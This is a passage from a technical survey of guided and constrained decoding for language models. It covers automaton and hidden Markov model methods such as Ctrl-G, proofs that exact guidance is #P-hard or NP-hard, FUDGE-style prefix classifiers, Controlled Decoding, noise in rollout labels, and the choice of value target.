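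*The Parser Already Knows* moves most of this work to a training stage. Its correction, SHIM, is a small model that uses the candidate token and the parser's record of the text's position in the grammar to predict the chance that the finished text will be valid. For each grammar, the researchers had Mistral-7B-Instruct write 1,000 texts without a mask and trained SHIM on which of them were valid. During decoding, the program multiplies each permitted token's probability by SHIM's prediction.

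On 14 grammars for formulas about strings of bits, the simplest version of SHIM with access to the parser reduced the average KL divergence from 0.16 to 0.04. It took 2.5 seconds per text, compared with 3.0 for masking alone. ASAp, which the researchers stopped after 100 samples per grammar, averaged 0.35 and took 16.6 seconds. These figures cover only valid texts that the model produced in 1,000 unmasked attempts, and so omit rarer ones. On four database queries, SHIM improved on masking for three and did worse on the fourth, which combined several tables. One likely weakness is that SHIM makes the same prediction for any two prefixes with the same recent parser record and candidate token, even if the language model would continue them very differently.

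Dang and colleagues use a hidden Markov model to estimate the chance of compliance. This is a much simpler model of text, trained to imitate the language model, and a program can calculate exactly how likely it is to complete the text validly. Because it is only an imitation, the program also writes several responses in parallel, dropping unpromising ones and copying better ones. On the function calls in JSON, this method was correct 70.5 percent of the time with four parallel responses, while masking was correct 69.7 percent of the time with 16. But generating each token took three to ten times as long as without constraints, compared with 1.1 times for masking.

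The results for database queries suggest that the probabilities aren't always worth the extra time. With eight parallel responses, masking was correct 67.2 percent of the time, the hidden Markov model 69.1 percent, and the mask that only checks whether a valid ending fits into the remaining tokens 69.0 percent. That last mask was almost as fast as ordinary masking. With a single response, the hidden Markov model was correct 56.2 percent of the time and masking 59.8 percent.

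Another option is to change the language model itself. *GrammarRL* gives an example in which the grammar rules out the model's most probable words, "great" and "huge". The most probable permitted word is then "real", which leads to "real disaster" when the right answer is "major success". The method trains the model on texts it generates under the mask, rewarding those to which the original model assigns high probability without the mask and from which that model can reconstruct the input. Scores rose by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks and three model sizes, with no extra computation during generation, but each new grammar requires new training.

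The same experiments tested whether a more faithful distribution gives better answers. A one-billion-parameter Llama model generated ten texts under the mask, and a scorer chose among them. Adjusting the choice for the distortion caused by masking raised the score from 0.430 to 0.442 for classifying scientific abstracts and from 0.488 to 0.511 for finding names in text. It lowered the score from 0.346 to 0.302 for translating English into written sign-language notation.

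## How hard is the exact signal to compute?

For some language models, computing the exact signal for "write exactly 100 tokens" is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. The hard part is computing the prefix value, which is an average over every way the response could continue. This is manageable when a limited number of states can summarise both the text model and the rule. Language models are not that simple, so some methods compute the prefix values with a simpler model that imitates the language model.

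### Too many continuations to add up

A program can check whether a finished response ends with "so the answer is" by reading only the last few words. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) uses this instruction to show why a prefix is harder to evaluate. The prefix's value is the total probability of all continuations that end with the phrase. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 50 tokens still to write, there are 10^250 possible continuations.

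A sum with that many terms can still be easy to compute. If a model chose every word independently, the probability of a text ending in "love" would be the probability of that word, as Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025) note in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*. This shortcut fails for a language model because each word depends on all the earlier ones. Settling whether another shortcut always exists requires a proof.

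### A model that stops on time only if a formula is true

Pachet and Roy answer this question by building a language model around a logical formula, such as (x1 or not x2 or x3) and (not x1 or not x3). An assignment sets each variable to 1 (true) or 0 (false), and it satisfies the formula if it makes the formula true. Checking one assignment is quick, but counting all the satisfying ones, a problem called #SAT, is #P-hard. This means that an efficient method for #SAT would also efficiently count the solutions of every problem whose solutions a program can check efficiently.

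For a formula with m variables, the model first writes m tokens, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, which together form a random assignment. If the assignment makes the formula true, the model ends the response. If not, it writes one filler token and then ends the response. Every next-token probability is easy to compute, since the hardest step is checking a single assignment.

The response has exactly m tokens before the end-of-sequence token only if its assignment satisfies the formula. In the example, 5 of the 8 assignments satisfy it, so the probability of stopping after exactly m tokens is 5/8. In general, this probability is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^m. Multiplying it by 2^m gives the count, so computing the probability is also #P-hard.

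The exact signal depends on such counts starting at the first token. Three of the five satisfying assignments start with 0, so a model under exact guidance must write 0 first with probability 0.6. A program can list all the cases for three variables, but 100 variables have about 10^30 cases, which is too many to list.

The instruction can be checked just by counting tokens, so all the difficulty comes from the model. The result also holds for exact syllable counts, because a program that could handle any syllable count could also handle the case where every token counts as one syllable. By contrast, "begin with 'Dear'" is easy for any model, because a program can write "Dear" and let the model continue.

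In practice, an estimate from rollouts is often good enough. If 5/8 of responses stop on time, a thousand rollouts will come close to that figure. But if a formula with 100 variables has a single satisfying assignment, rollouts will almost certainly miss it and give an estimate of zero. A method that always came within, say, a factor of two of the true value would have to distinguish zero from a tiny positive number, so it would decide whether the formula has any satisfying assignment. This problem, SAT, is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions a program can check efficiently.

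The problem remains hard when we look for one good response instead of the right distribution. Pachet and Roy prove that finding a model's single most probable response is NP-hard. In their construction, each response containing a satisfying assignment for a Boolean formula is twice as likely as any response without one, so the most probable response shows whether the formula has a solution.

### Can training replace the sum?

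If P differs from NP, developers cannot in general avoid computing values by training a new model whose ordinary next-token probabilities already equal the guided ones. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that they differ.

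According to the theorem, there are a language model and a yes-or-no test, both running in polynomial time, for which no polynomial-time language model can generate all the compliant responses and no others. This holds even if the new model's relative probabilities for those responses are allowed to be wrong.

The proof uses responses that consist of a formula, a separator and an assignment. The base model can write any such pair, and the test accepts a response if the assignment satisfies the formula. With the formula above, the test would accept 1 1 0 and reject 0 1 0. Suppose that an efficient model could write all the accepted responses and no others. It could start a response with a given formula if and only if that formula had a solution. A program could then check whether a new formula has a solution by feeding it to the model token by token and seeing whether the model gives it a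 positive probability. This would solve SAT in polynomial time, which contradicts the assumption.

The idea goes back to *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021), which also used formulas followed by their solutions. Its version covers models that get more parameters as the texts get longer, however much data and computation went into finding them. Under a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, the number of parameters would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. The paper also proves that approximating the next-token probabilities to within a constant factor is hard, even if every text has a positive probability. This matters because ordinary language models rarely give any token a probability of exactly zero.

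Both theorems apply to models that write the response directly, with limited computation per token. Lin and colleagues show that hidden text before the response can remove the limit. For example, a program could sample an assignment in a hidden scratchpad and then write a formula that the assignment satisfies, so every formula it wrote would have a solution. But the probability of a given visible text would then be hard to compute, because many different scratchpads could have led to it.

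The theorems also don't apply to rejection sampling, because it may discard responses and try again, but it is slow when the base model rarely complies. When Kim and colleagues sampled 30-token texts from Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model, only 0.23 percent contained the required string "amazing", so rejection sampling would need about 430 attempts per accepted text. Their method, GUARD, first trains a model to imitate the compliant responses and then applies rejection sampling to that model. Its output always complies, and the KL divergence of its distribution from the exact one was 0.63. The divergence was 6.06 for a simple program that forced "amazing" into the last position whenever it had not yet appeared.

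### What do these proofs show about ordinary text?

The proofs rule out a method that is efficient for every model and every rule. They do not show that the values are hard to compute for a particular language model writing about vaccines, and the models they use are unlike anything a developer would use. Lin and colleagues leave open whether most rules that are easy to check cause the same trouble. They connect this to how hard problems such as SAT are on average, a topic on which most questions are unanswered. The proofs also concern how the amount of computation grows with length, so they do not establish how much a 100-token response needs. None of them relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a separate conjecture about the time needed to solve SAT. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's AI refuted this hypothesis in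 October 2026 with a machine-checked proof.

Nobody has an exact method for ordinary language models, even when the rule is very simple. Kim and colleagues discuss a ban on a single word, such as "malaria". An exact signal must already lower the probability of "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of", because that prefix so often leads to the banned word. They know of no way to compute this correction and doubt that there is one.

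Pachet and Roy suggest that their results explain why language models often miss a syllable count by one or produce a near rhyme. But these errors are weak evidence that the exact signal is hard to compute, because a model that writes from a prompt alone doesn't explicitly compute prefix values and could miss the target even if the computation were easy.

### When both sides have finitely many states

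The exact value is easy to compute if the text model and the rule both have limited memory. For the rule, this means it can be written as a finite automaton, whose state is all that the program has to store about the text so far. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a text that must contain "gets cold". The automaton needs three states: the phrase has not started, the last word was "gets", and the phrase has appeared.

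The text model can be a hidden Markov model, which moves between a fixed number of hidden states. At each step, it draws its next hidden state with probabilities that depend only on the current one, then draws a token with probabilities that depend only on the new state. Different prefixes that lead to the same hidden state therefore give every continuation the same probability.

A program can therefore compute one value for each combination of hidden state, automaton state and number of tokens left, instead of one for each prefix. It works backwards from the end. With no tokens left, the value is 1 if the automaton accepts the text and 0 if it doesn't. With k tokens left, the value is

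V(k, z, s) = Σ p(z′ | z) × p(x | z′) × V(k − 1, z′, s′)

where z is the hidden state, s is the automaton state, and the sum runs over every next hidden state z′ and every next token x. The automaton moves from s to s′ when it reads x. This is dynamic programming, which means solving small problems once and reusing the answers.

Suppose the lighthouse keeper has to say "lamp" before the response runs out of tokens. An invented hidden Markov model has two hidden states, weather and work. It moves from weather to work with probability 0.2 and from work to weather with probability 0.4, and otherwise stays where it is. It writes "lamp" with probability 0.5 in the work state and never in the weather state. If the keeper hasn't said "lamp" yet, the values are as follows.

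| Tokens left | Latest token about weather | Latest token about work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

Each row depends only on the row above it. For instance, the 0.21 is 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.30) + 0.8 × 0.10. The first term is for moving to work, where the next token is "lamp" half the time and the chance is 0.30 otherwise. The second term is for staying with the weather. Once "lamp" has appeared, the value is 1 in every row.

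Both the model and the rule need this kind of structure. The construction with the logical formula shows that a simple rule does not help if the model is complicated. Ahmed and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which the model generates every token independently but a neural network evaluates the finished text. Computing the value is then intractable even if the network is a single neuron.

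### How Ctrl-G uses a simpler model

Zhang and colleagues' method, Ctrl-G, generates text with the language model and uses a hidden Markov model only to estimate the values. It extends GeLaTo, a 2023 method by some of the same researchers. GeLaTo could only require that certain keywords appear in the text, and it had only worked with models of about 0.1 billion parameters.

The first step is to distill the language model into a hidden Markov model. The language model generates many texts without any constraint, and the researchers train the hidden Markov model on them to match the language model's probabilities as closely as possible. They do this once per language model, and the same hidden Markov model works for any later rule. For TULU2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, they used 5 million texts and a hidden Markov model with 32,768 hidden states and about 2 billion parameters. Roughly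 half of those parameters are the probabilities of moving from one hidden state to another.

Next, a developer writes the rule as a finite automaton. Standard algorithms can build one from a list of phrases. They can also merge several automata into one that accepts only texts that meet all the rules. The backward computation then gives the joint value of, for example, a word limit and a required phrase, which can't be worked out from the two separate values. But the merged automaton can get large because it may need a state for every combination of the original states.

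Before writing starts, the program fills in the table of values. At each step, it multiplies the language model's probability for every token by the hidden Markov model's estimate of the chance of compliance after that token, then renormalises. Suppose that four tokens remain in the lighthouse example and the latest one was about the weather. The language model gives "fog" a probability of 0.70, "oil" 0.25 and "lamp" 0.05. Three tokens will remain after this one, so the chances of compliance are 0.31, 0.51 and 1. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.396, gives new probabilities of 0.55, 0.32 and 0.13. "Lamp" is now more than twice as likely as before, and "oil" has gained because talk of work tends to lead to the lamp. In a real hidden Markov model, a token doesn't reveal the hidden state, so the program keeps a probability for each state and averages over them.

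Computing the exact signal takes total time proportional to the product of the number of tokens, the number of transitions in the automaton, and the square of the number of hidden states. In tests with TULU2-7B, the extra time per token grew with the size of the automaton but not with the length of the text. The language model's own time per token grows with length, so it accounts for most of the time in long texts.

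### Results

The first test was CommonGen, in which a model must write a sentence that uses three to five given words in any grammatical form. With GPT2-large as the base model, Ctrl-G and GeLaTo both used all the words every time. Ctrl-G's sentences were more similar to human-written ones, scoring 31.5 on BLEU-4, a measure of overlapping phrases, against 29.0 for GeLaTo. FUDGE, which estimates the chance of compliance with a trained classifier, used all the words in only 47 percent of its sentences.

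In a larger test, Zhang and colleagues took 800 story passages and had models either continue a story or fill a gap in the middle. Most of the tasks also required up to three given phrases, a word count within a given range, or both. Human raters scored the text's quality from 1 to 5 without knowing the constraints.

| | Ctrl-G with TULU2-7B | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | TULU2-7B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
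| Continuation, constraints met | 100% | 57% | 43% | 23% |
| Continuation, quality | 4.08 | 4.40 | 4.38 | 3.83 |
| Gap, constraints met | 100% | 36% | 29% | 12% |
| Gap, quality | 3.67 | 3.44 | 2.27 | 2.71 |

The gap task suits Ctrl-G because the rule can include the text after the gap. The language model sees only the text before the gap, and the hidden Markov model steers it towards a passage that leads into the rest of the story.

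The comparison puts the other systems at an unnecessary disadvantage. Each system generated 128 candidates per task, and the researchers kept the most probable one without checking whether it complied. Counting words and searching for phrases takes almost no time, and choosing the most probable compliant candidate would probably have closed part of the gap. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also long outdated. The comparison with TULU2-7B without guidance is more informative because it shows that guidance achieved full compliance without lowering average quality.

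Another experiment used a hard rule to approximate a soft instruction. On 293 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, TULU2-7B had failed to use all the numbers in the question. Requiring those numbers to appear in its reasoning raised its accuracy on these problems from 24.9 to 28.3 percent. The gain may be small because a model can mention a number without using it correctly.

*Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) uses the method while training Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters to do mathematics by reinforcement learning. Guidance makes phrases such as "working backwards" appear in some of the practice solutions, so that the models try ways of reasoning they would rarely use on their own. The program computes exactly how much it changes each token's probability, so the training can correct for the guidance.

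### Which part of the guarantee survives?

Ctrl-G's output always satisfies the rule, even though its values are only estimates. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) gives a short proof for a closely related method. At the last token, the automaton determines whether each candidate would complete a compliant text, so the value is exactly 1 or 0 rather than an estimate, and the program cannot draw a token with a value of 0. The guarantee therefore holds even when the hidden Markov model fits the text poorly. A model trained only on recipes would still make the lighthouse keeper mention the lamp, though probably in odd places.

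The proof assumes that some token keeps a positive probability at every step. As with the exact signal, this assumption may fail if software discards all but the most probable tokens.

The relative probabilities of compliant responses are not guaranteed to be correct. In the example, the hidden Markov model's estimate with four tokens left is 0.400, but the average of its estimates one token later, weighted by the language model's probabilities, is 0.396. With exact values, the two numbers would be equal, because each exact value is the weighted average of the values one token later. The mismatch makes responses that start with this prefix about 1 percent too likely. If the same error occurred in the same direction at each of 100 tokens, it would make a response 2.7 times as likely as it should be.

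Kim and colleagues point out that the work on GeLaTo measured how well its output did on tasks, not how far it was from the exact distribution. Output can get good quality ratings even when its distribution is considerably distorted. The single-response results on database queries in the previous section suggest that the imitation can also be poor enough to make the output worse.

### Rules that need too many states

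If responses have a maximum length, every rule has a finite automaton that can check it, but that automaton may be far too large to build. Nested brackets of several kinds are a problem because the automaton needs a separate state for each possible sequence of open brackets, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the depth of nesting. Scribner, Vergari and Belle (2026), in *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models*, replace the automaton with one that keeps a stack of open brackets, which covers the grammars of many programming languages. Computing the exact value under a hidden Markov model then takes polynomial time. In tests with two hidden states and up to ten tokens, their program's values matched those from listing every possible text. To use it with a language model, developers still have to handle tokens that don't line up with the grammar's symbols.

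*Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) also improves the approximation of the language model, using a hidden Markov model whose probabilities depend on the text so far. The hidden Markov model can still compute exactly how likely its own continuations are to end within the next k tokens or to contain a given word.

Nobody can write an automaton of manageable size for a polite tone or a dangerous answer. TRACE, which the section on personas covers, also starts from a hidden Markov model but does not need such an automaton. Ahmed and colleagues simplify both the language model and the classifier that scores the text. For each likely next token, their program drafts one continuation and considers variations on it, treating the choices at different positions as independent. It also replaces the classifier with a linear approximation around that draft. A simple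 formula then gives the average score over all the variations. In experiments on toxicity, sentiment and topic, more than 95 percent of the resulting texts met the requirement according to the classifier. But the estimates stay approximate up to the end, so unlike Ctrl-G, the method cannot guarantee compliance.

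## How can a model learn to predict how an unfinished text will turn out?

A model can learn to predict outcomes by training on finished responses. The base model writes many complete responses, a judge gives each one a single score, and developers train a second model to predict that score from every prefix of the response. With enough data and a suitable training loss, the predictions approach the prefix values. The method doesn't require writing the instruction as an automaton, so it also works for properties such as whether a response is polite or dangerous. The predictions are least reliable for prefixes that the base model rarely writes, and guidance often leads to such prefixes.

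### From final scores to prefix values

Suppose the base model writes a reply as the lighthouse keeper that begins "Aye, the lamp" and stays in character to the end. The judge gives it a 1, and each of its prefixes becomes a training example with that label. Another reply begins the same way, but the keeper later checks a phone, so each of its prefixes gets the label 0. The shared opening now appears in the data with both labels. The predictor's input is only the prefix, so it can't match both labels, and its best prediction depends on how the training loss measures errors.

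In the earlier example with tokens A and B, 600 of 1,000 responses start with A, and 60 of those comply. If the predictor gives A the value v, its total squared error is 60 × (1 − v)² + 540 × v². This is smallest at v = 60/600 = 0.1, which is the prefix value. Log loss, which is −ln v for a label of 1 and −ln(1 − v) for a label of 0, is also smallest at v = 0.1. Other losses can be smallest at a different value. For example, absolute error is smallest at the median label, which is 0 for A and 1 for B, so a guided model using those values would never start with A.

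The labels are crude, since a single response shows only one way a prefix can turn out. But Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under squared error, training on them changes the predictor in the same direction on average as training on the exact values would. So in principle, one response per prompt is enough if there are enough prompts.

The training responses must come from the base model, using the same prompts and sampling settings as in actual use. The predictor would learn the wrong averages from another model's responses or from text written by people.

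For a graded reward r, the label for the exact signal is exp(r/β) rather than r. The average of exp(r/β) is over the base model's responses, so a program can estimate it by sampling several of them. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) estimates the value of a prompt this way. If the reward is always 1 or 0, a predictor of the chance of success p is enough, because the average is then 1 − p + p × exp(1/β). With finer grades and a small β, the labels become hard to learn from. At β = 0.1, a response with a reward of 1 weighs about 22,000 times as much as one with a reward of 0, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the sample includes a few excellent responses.

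### FUDGE and the first future discriminators

The name "future discriminator" comes from *FUDGE* (Future Discriminators for Generation; Yang and Klein, 2021). *FUDGE* uses the exact rule for hard constraints, which follows from Bayes' rule, but replaces the prefix value V(s + t) with a classifier's prediction. The classifier is trained on all prefixes of labelled texts.

Earlier methods of this kind mostly checked whether the text already had the attribute. In one of Yang and Klein's examples, a line of verse has to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, writing "clear" would have put the rhyme on the eighth, so the program wrote "pretty" first and then "clear" on the tenth.

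The classifier has to score every candidate token at every step, so Yang and Klein kept it small and only scored the base model's 200 most probable tokens. In a test on writing about a given topic, scoring only 100 tokens lowered the success score from 0.59 to 0.54, while scoring 400 raised it only to 0.61. Because of this cut-off and the classifier's errors, FUDGE can't guarantee that a text has the attribute.

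### Combining several attributes

When each attribute has its own classifier, FUDGE multiplies their predictions. For example, a verse line has to rhyme, fit the metre, and end a sentence, so Yang and Klein trained a classifier for each requirement. This let them learn from 10 million texts generated by the base model, GPT2-Medium, even though the texts contained essentially no correct couplets. A single classifier for all three requirements would have had almost no positive examples.

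Multiplying the attributes' probabilities is exact if the attributes are independent among the continuations of each candidate token. Yang and Klein expected this to be roughly true for verse, but it can fail badly elsewhere. Suppose that after one candidate token, half of the lighthouse keeper's continuations are short enough and the same half are in character, so 50 percent meet both requirements. After another token, 60 percent are short enough and 60 percent are in character, but only 20 percent meet both requirements. The products are 0.25 and 0.36, so FUDGE would favour the second token, although the first is two and a half times as likely to lead to a fully compliant reply.

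Dependence is harmless if it makes the product too low by the same factor for every candidate, because renormalising removes the error. A developer who suspects a stronger dependence can train one classifier on the joint label. Each new combination then needs its own training, and rare combinations need a lot of data.

### What FUDGE achieved

Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on three tasks. The first was completing couplets: FUDGE was given the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had to write the second. The second was topic control, in which it wrote 420 short texts on seven topics, scored by the average number of different topic words they contained from a list the method had not seen. The third was translating informal Spanish conversations into more formal English, with BLEU measuring the overlap with reference translations.

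| Task and measure | Base model | FUDGE | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couplets that meet all requirements | 0% | 44% | 21% (fine-tuned model) |
| Unseen topic words per text | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.48 (PPLM) |
| Translation, probability of being formal | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.96 (rewriting afterwards) |
| Translation, BLEU | 17.0 | 18.0 | 7.9 (rewriting afterwards) |

PPLM, a 2019 method, changes the base model's internal activations while it writes. It took a few hours to produce the topic texts, while FUDGE took 15 minutes. FUDGE's lines passed the couplet test 44 percent of the time, but this score is weak evidence of the quality of the verse. Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45 percent of the time, because the checker rejects loose rhymes and old pronunciations.

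The topic test also included a simpler method that gives a fixed bonus to every word on the topic list. Its texts often ended up repeating those words, and human raters gave them 2.5 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 4.2 for FUDGE's texts.

The translations became only slightly more formal. This may be because the classifier learned from people's formal and informal writing instead of the translation model's output, so it was not estimating that model's prefix values.

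*Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch, 2025) applied FUDGE to a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as a conversation partner for students of Japanese. The classifier predicts a sentence's difficulty from its beginning. Six students judged 36 replies per method, and the share they could understand rose from 39.4 percent with prompting alone to 83.3 percent with FUDGE. With prompting alone, the model's replies drifted back towards near-native difficulty as the conversation went on.

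Jin and colleagues, however, changed the formula to a weighted average of the base model's scores and the classifier's. In the study with students, the classifier's weight was 0.8, so the base model's preferences had much less influence than under Bayes' rule. In the team's own tests, fluency fell sharply once the classifier's weight passed 0.9. They suspect that the text stayed fluent up to that point because the program considered only the base model's 50 most probable tokens.

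### Two ways to train a prefix scorer

Mudgal and colleagues' method, Controlled Decoding, extends this approach from yes-or-no attributes to rewards. They compare two ways of training the scorer. CD-FUDGE learns from rollouts, as described above. If v(s) is the scorer's estimate for prefix s and r is the final reward, its loss for a response is

½ Σ (v(s) − r)²

where the sum runs over all prefixes of the response. CD-Q replaces the final reward with the scorer's own estimates one token later:

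½ Σ (v(s) − Σ p(t | s) × v(s + t))²

The inner sum runs over all possible next tokens t. Once a response has ended, the target is its actual reward. This loss relies on the fact that the exact value of a prefix equals the average of the values one token later (the Bellman equation). In the A/B example, CD-FUDGE would train the estimate for the start of the response on a mixture of ones and zeros. Once CD-Q has learned the values of A and B, its target for that estimate is always their weighted average, 0.42.

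CD-Q's labels are less noisy, and its training texts don't have to come from the base model, because the loss weights each next token by the base model's probability. But it needs those probabilities during training, and an error in a later estimate becomes part of the target for earlier ones.

Mudgal and colleagues' main experiment used response length as the reward, because a program can measure it without error. They tried to make PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, write longer replies to Reddit conversations while staying close to its usual text. When the two scorers, CD-Q and CD-FUDGE, adjusted one token at a time, both gave a better trade-off between length and KL divergence than DPO and IPO, two methods that retrain the model. When the scorers chose among short blocks of text, CD-Q with six candidates per block matched best-of-N with 50 full responses, but CD-FUDGE did much worse. CD-FUDGE's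 length predictions on finished responses were much noisier than CD-Q's, and the researchers suspect this is why it did worse.

The results were weaker when the reward was a learned judgment of how helpful and harmless a reply is. Adjusting one token at a time brought little improvement. On pairs of finished replies, the original reward model agreed with people's preferences 71 percent of the time and both prefix scorers only 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The scorers had therefore lost much of the reward model's information even when there was nothing left to predict. Mudgal and colleagues attribute this to noisy training data.

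A CD-Q scorer trained for PaLM 2-XXS also worked with larger PaLM 2 models, where it performed about as well as best-of-N, so the scorers were less tied to one base model than the theory might suggest. The prefix values may still differ between models, since choosing among candidates only requires ranking them well.

### Noise in rollout labels

A program can sample several rollouts from the same prefix, rather than one response per prompt, and label the prefix with the share that succeed. If the prefix's true chance of success is p and the program samples N rollouts, the standard error of this share is √(p(1 − p)/N). With p = 0.5 and eight rollouts, the standard error is 0.18, and the label will be at most 0.25 or at least 0.75 more than a quarter of the time. If two prefixes have true chances of 0.5 and 0.6, and each gets eight rollouts, the worse one gets the higher label about one time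 in four.

Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts. For rare outcomes, the standard error understates the problem. If 1 percent of continuations succeed, there is a 92 percent chance that all eight rollouts fail. The label would then be 0, which would rule the token out.

A trained predictor can be more accurate than its labels because it pools evidence from similar prefixes. But the amount of evidence is easy to overestimate, because labelling every prefix of a 200-token response with the final score produces 200 training examples from a single score. A large predictor can memorise these scores instead of learning patterns shared across responses.

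Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a predictor that also estimates its own reliability. The predictor, BetaPRM, is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution to a mathematics problem by the chance that the solution will reach the right answer. Each training label is the number of successes in 16 rollouts. BetaPRM predicts a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each chance of success between 0 and 1 is. The curve has a mean μ and a concentration κ, and its standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)). With μ = 0.5, a concentration of 3 gives a standard deviation of 0.25, and a concentration of 99 gives 0.05. Training raises the probability that the curve assigns to the observed count, so a narrow curve in the wrong place incurs a large loss.

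The usual loss, cross-entropy, is already lowest, when averaged over repeated rollouts, if the model predicts the true chance, for the same reason that log loss is. Li, Huang and colleagues argue instead that the usual training forces a model to fit the noise in K/16. BetaPRM mainly adds the estimate of reliability.

This estimate did help in choosing among 16 candidate solutions to problems that include images. Across four versions of the scorer, a selection rule that penalised unreliable steps was 1.29 to 3.37 percentage points more accurate than choosing by average score with a standard model. The program also used the estimate to decide when to stop generating candidates. It stopped if the best solution was reliably ahead, and otherwise rewrote a competing solution from a doubtful step. This used 17 to 34 percent fewer tokens than always generating 16 solutions and was slightly more accurate.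 Replacing the learned reliability with a formula based only on the predicted chance lowered accuracy in all eight comparisons.

These gains come from choosing among solutions and allocating computation. The rule for weighting next tokens uses only one number per token and doesn't take a reliability estimate as input. A developer could still weaken the guidance where reliability is low.

### Prefixes the base model seldom writes

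A predictor trained on the base model's responses is most accurate on the prefixes that appear most often in them, but guidance changes how often each prefix appears. Under exact guidance for a hard constraint, a prefix s becomes V(s)/V(start) times as likely as it was without guidance, where V(start) is the prefix value before the first token. No value exceeds 1, so this factor is at most 1/V(start). In the A/B example that limit is 2.4, and the training data covers the guided responses well. If the base model complies only once in 1,000 responses, the factor can reach 1,000, and a million training responses contain only about 1,000 compliant ones.

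An estimated signal has no such limit. Suppose the scorer wrongly doubles the probability of a certain kind of token, and the program draws 20 of them. The resulting prefix is about a million times as likely as it would be under the base model. The predictor's training data probably contained nothing like it, so training would not have corrected the mistake.

*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains the predictor again on guided responses. The base model first writes four responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the predictor learns from all their prefixes. The predictor then guides the base model, whose weights don't change, and is trained on the new responses after they are scored.

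In dialogues with a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, GPT-4 preferred the guided replies to the base model's 77.5 percent of the time. An earlier version of the paper, *Iterative Value Function Optimization for Guided Decoding* (2025), gives corresponding rates of 64.9 percent for a FUDGE-style scorer, 68.5 percent for VAS, which trains similarly to CD-Q, and 72.5 percent for retraining the model with DPO.

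The second round of training helped more in dialogue than in summarisation. In summarisation, the base model's average reward was 3.2. A FUDGE-style scorer raised it to 4.05, while the new method raised it to 4.25 after one round and 4.3 after two. In dialogue, the second round raised the reward from about 2.8 to 3.1, and a third raised it only to 3.15. The predictor again worked with models it had not been trained for. One trained on responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the rewards of the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions by about as much as it raised the original model's.

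The second round also changes what the predictor estimates, because its labels now show how a prefix turns out when the guided model, rather than the base model, finishes the response. Liu, Li and colleagues intend this, since their target is the average reward under the best guided model. But this target isn't the exact signal either, as a comparison of the possible targets shows.

### Average or best ending?

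Researchers disagree about whether a predictor should estimate the average reward. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, object that the prefix with the highest average may not be the one that can lead to the best response. In their example, the base model's completions of one prefix earn a reward of 6 half the time and −6 the other half, while its completions of another always earn 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so Controlled Decoding ranks the second prefix higher, although only the first can lead to the best response. They argue that a prefix's value should not depend on the base model, because the developer is trying to improve that model.

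FaRMA trains a model to give each prefix the same score as its highest-scoring one-token extension. Applied backward from the end of a response, this rule gives each prefix the reward of its best possible ending. In alternate steps, the model learns to score finished responses from pairs in which people preferred one response to the other.

The example counts against averaging the reward itself, but not against averaging exp(r/β). With β = 1, that average is about 202 for the first prefix and 55 for the second, so the exact rule favours the first prefix by a factor of 3.7. *Q♯* (2025) makes a similar criticism of Controlled Decoding but still averages over the base model's continuations. It proves that, as the penalty for leaving the base model goes to zero, Controlled Decoding can end up with a reward of 0.1 when the exact rule would get 1. Controlled Decoding can also move further from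 the base model than the exact rule does while getting a lower reward.

The dull and bold tokens from the section on exact signals show how much the choice of target matters. The dull token always leads to a reward of 0.5, while under the base model the bold token leads to a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The table uses β = 0.2, and its last column shows how strongly guidance would favour the bold token over the dull one.

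| Target | Dull token | Bold token | Factor in favour of bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward under the base model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Exact value, β ln V | 0.50 | 0.86 | 6.1 |
| Average reward under the exact guided model | 0.50 | 0.99 | 11.8 |
| Reward of the best ending | 0.50 | 1.00 | 12.2 |

Rohatgi and colleagues give a formula that explains the difference between the middle rows. The exact value is the highest average reward that any guided model could earn from this point, after subtracting β times its KL divergence. After the bold token, the guided model gets a reward of 1 about 99 percent of the time, but the KL penalty for steering there is 0.13. The target in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* leaves out this penalty, and so does the best ending.

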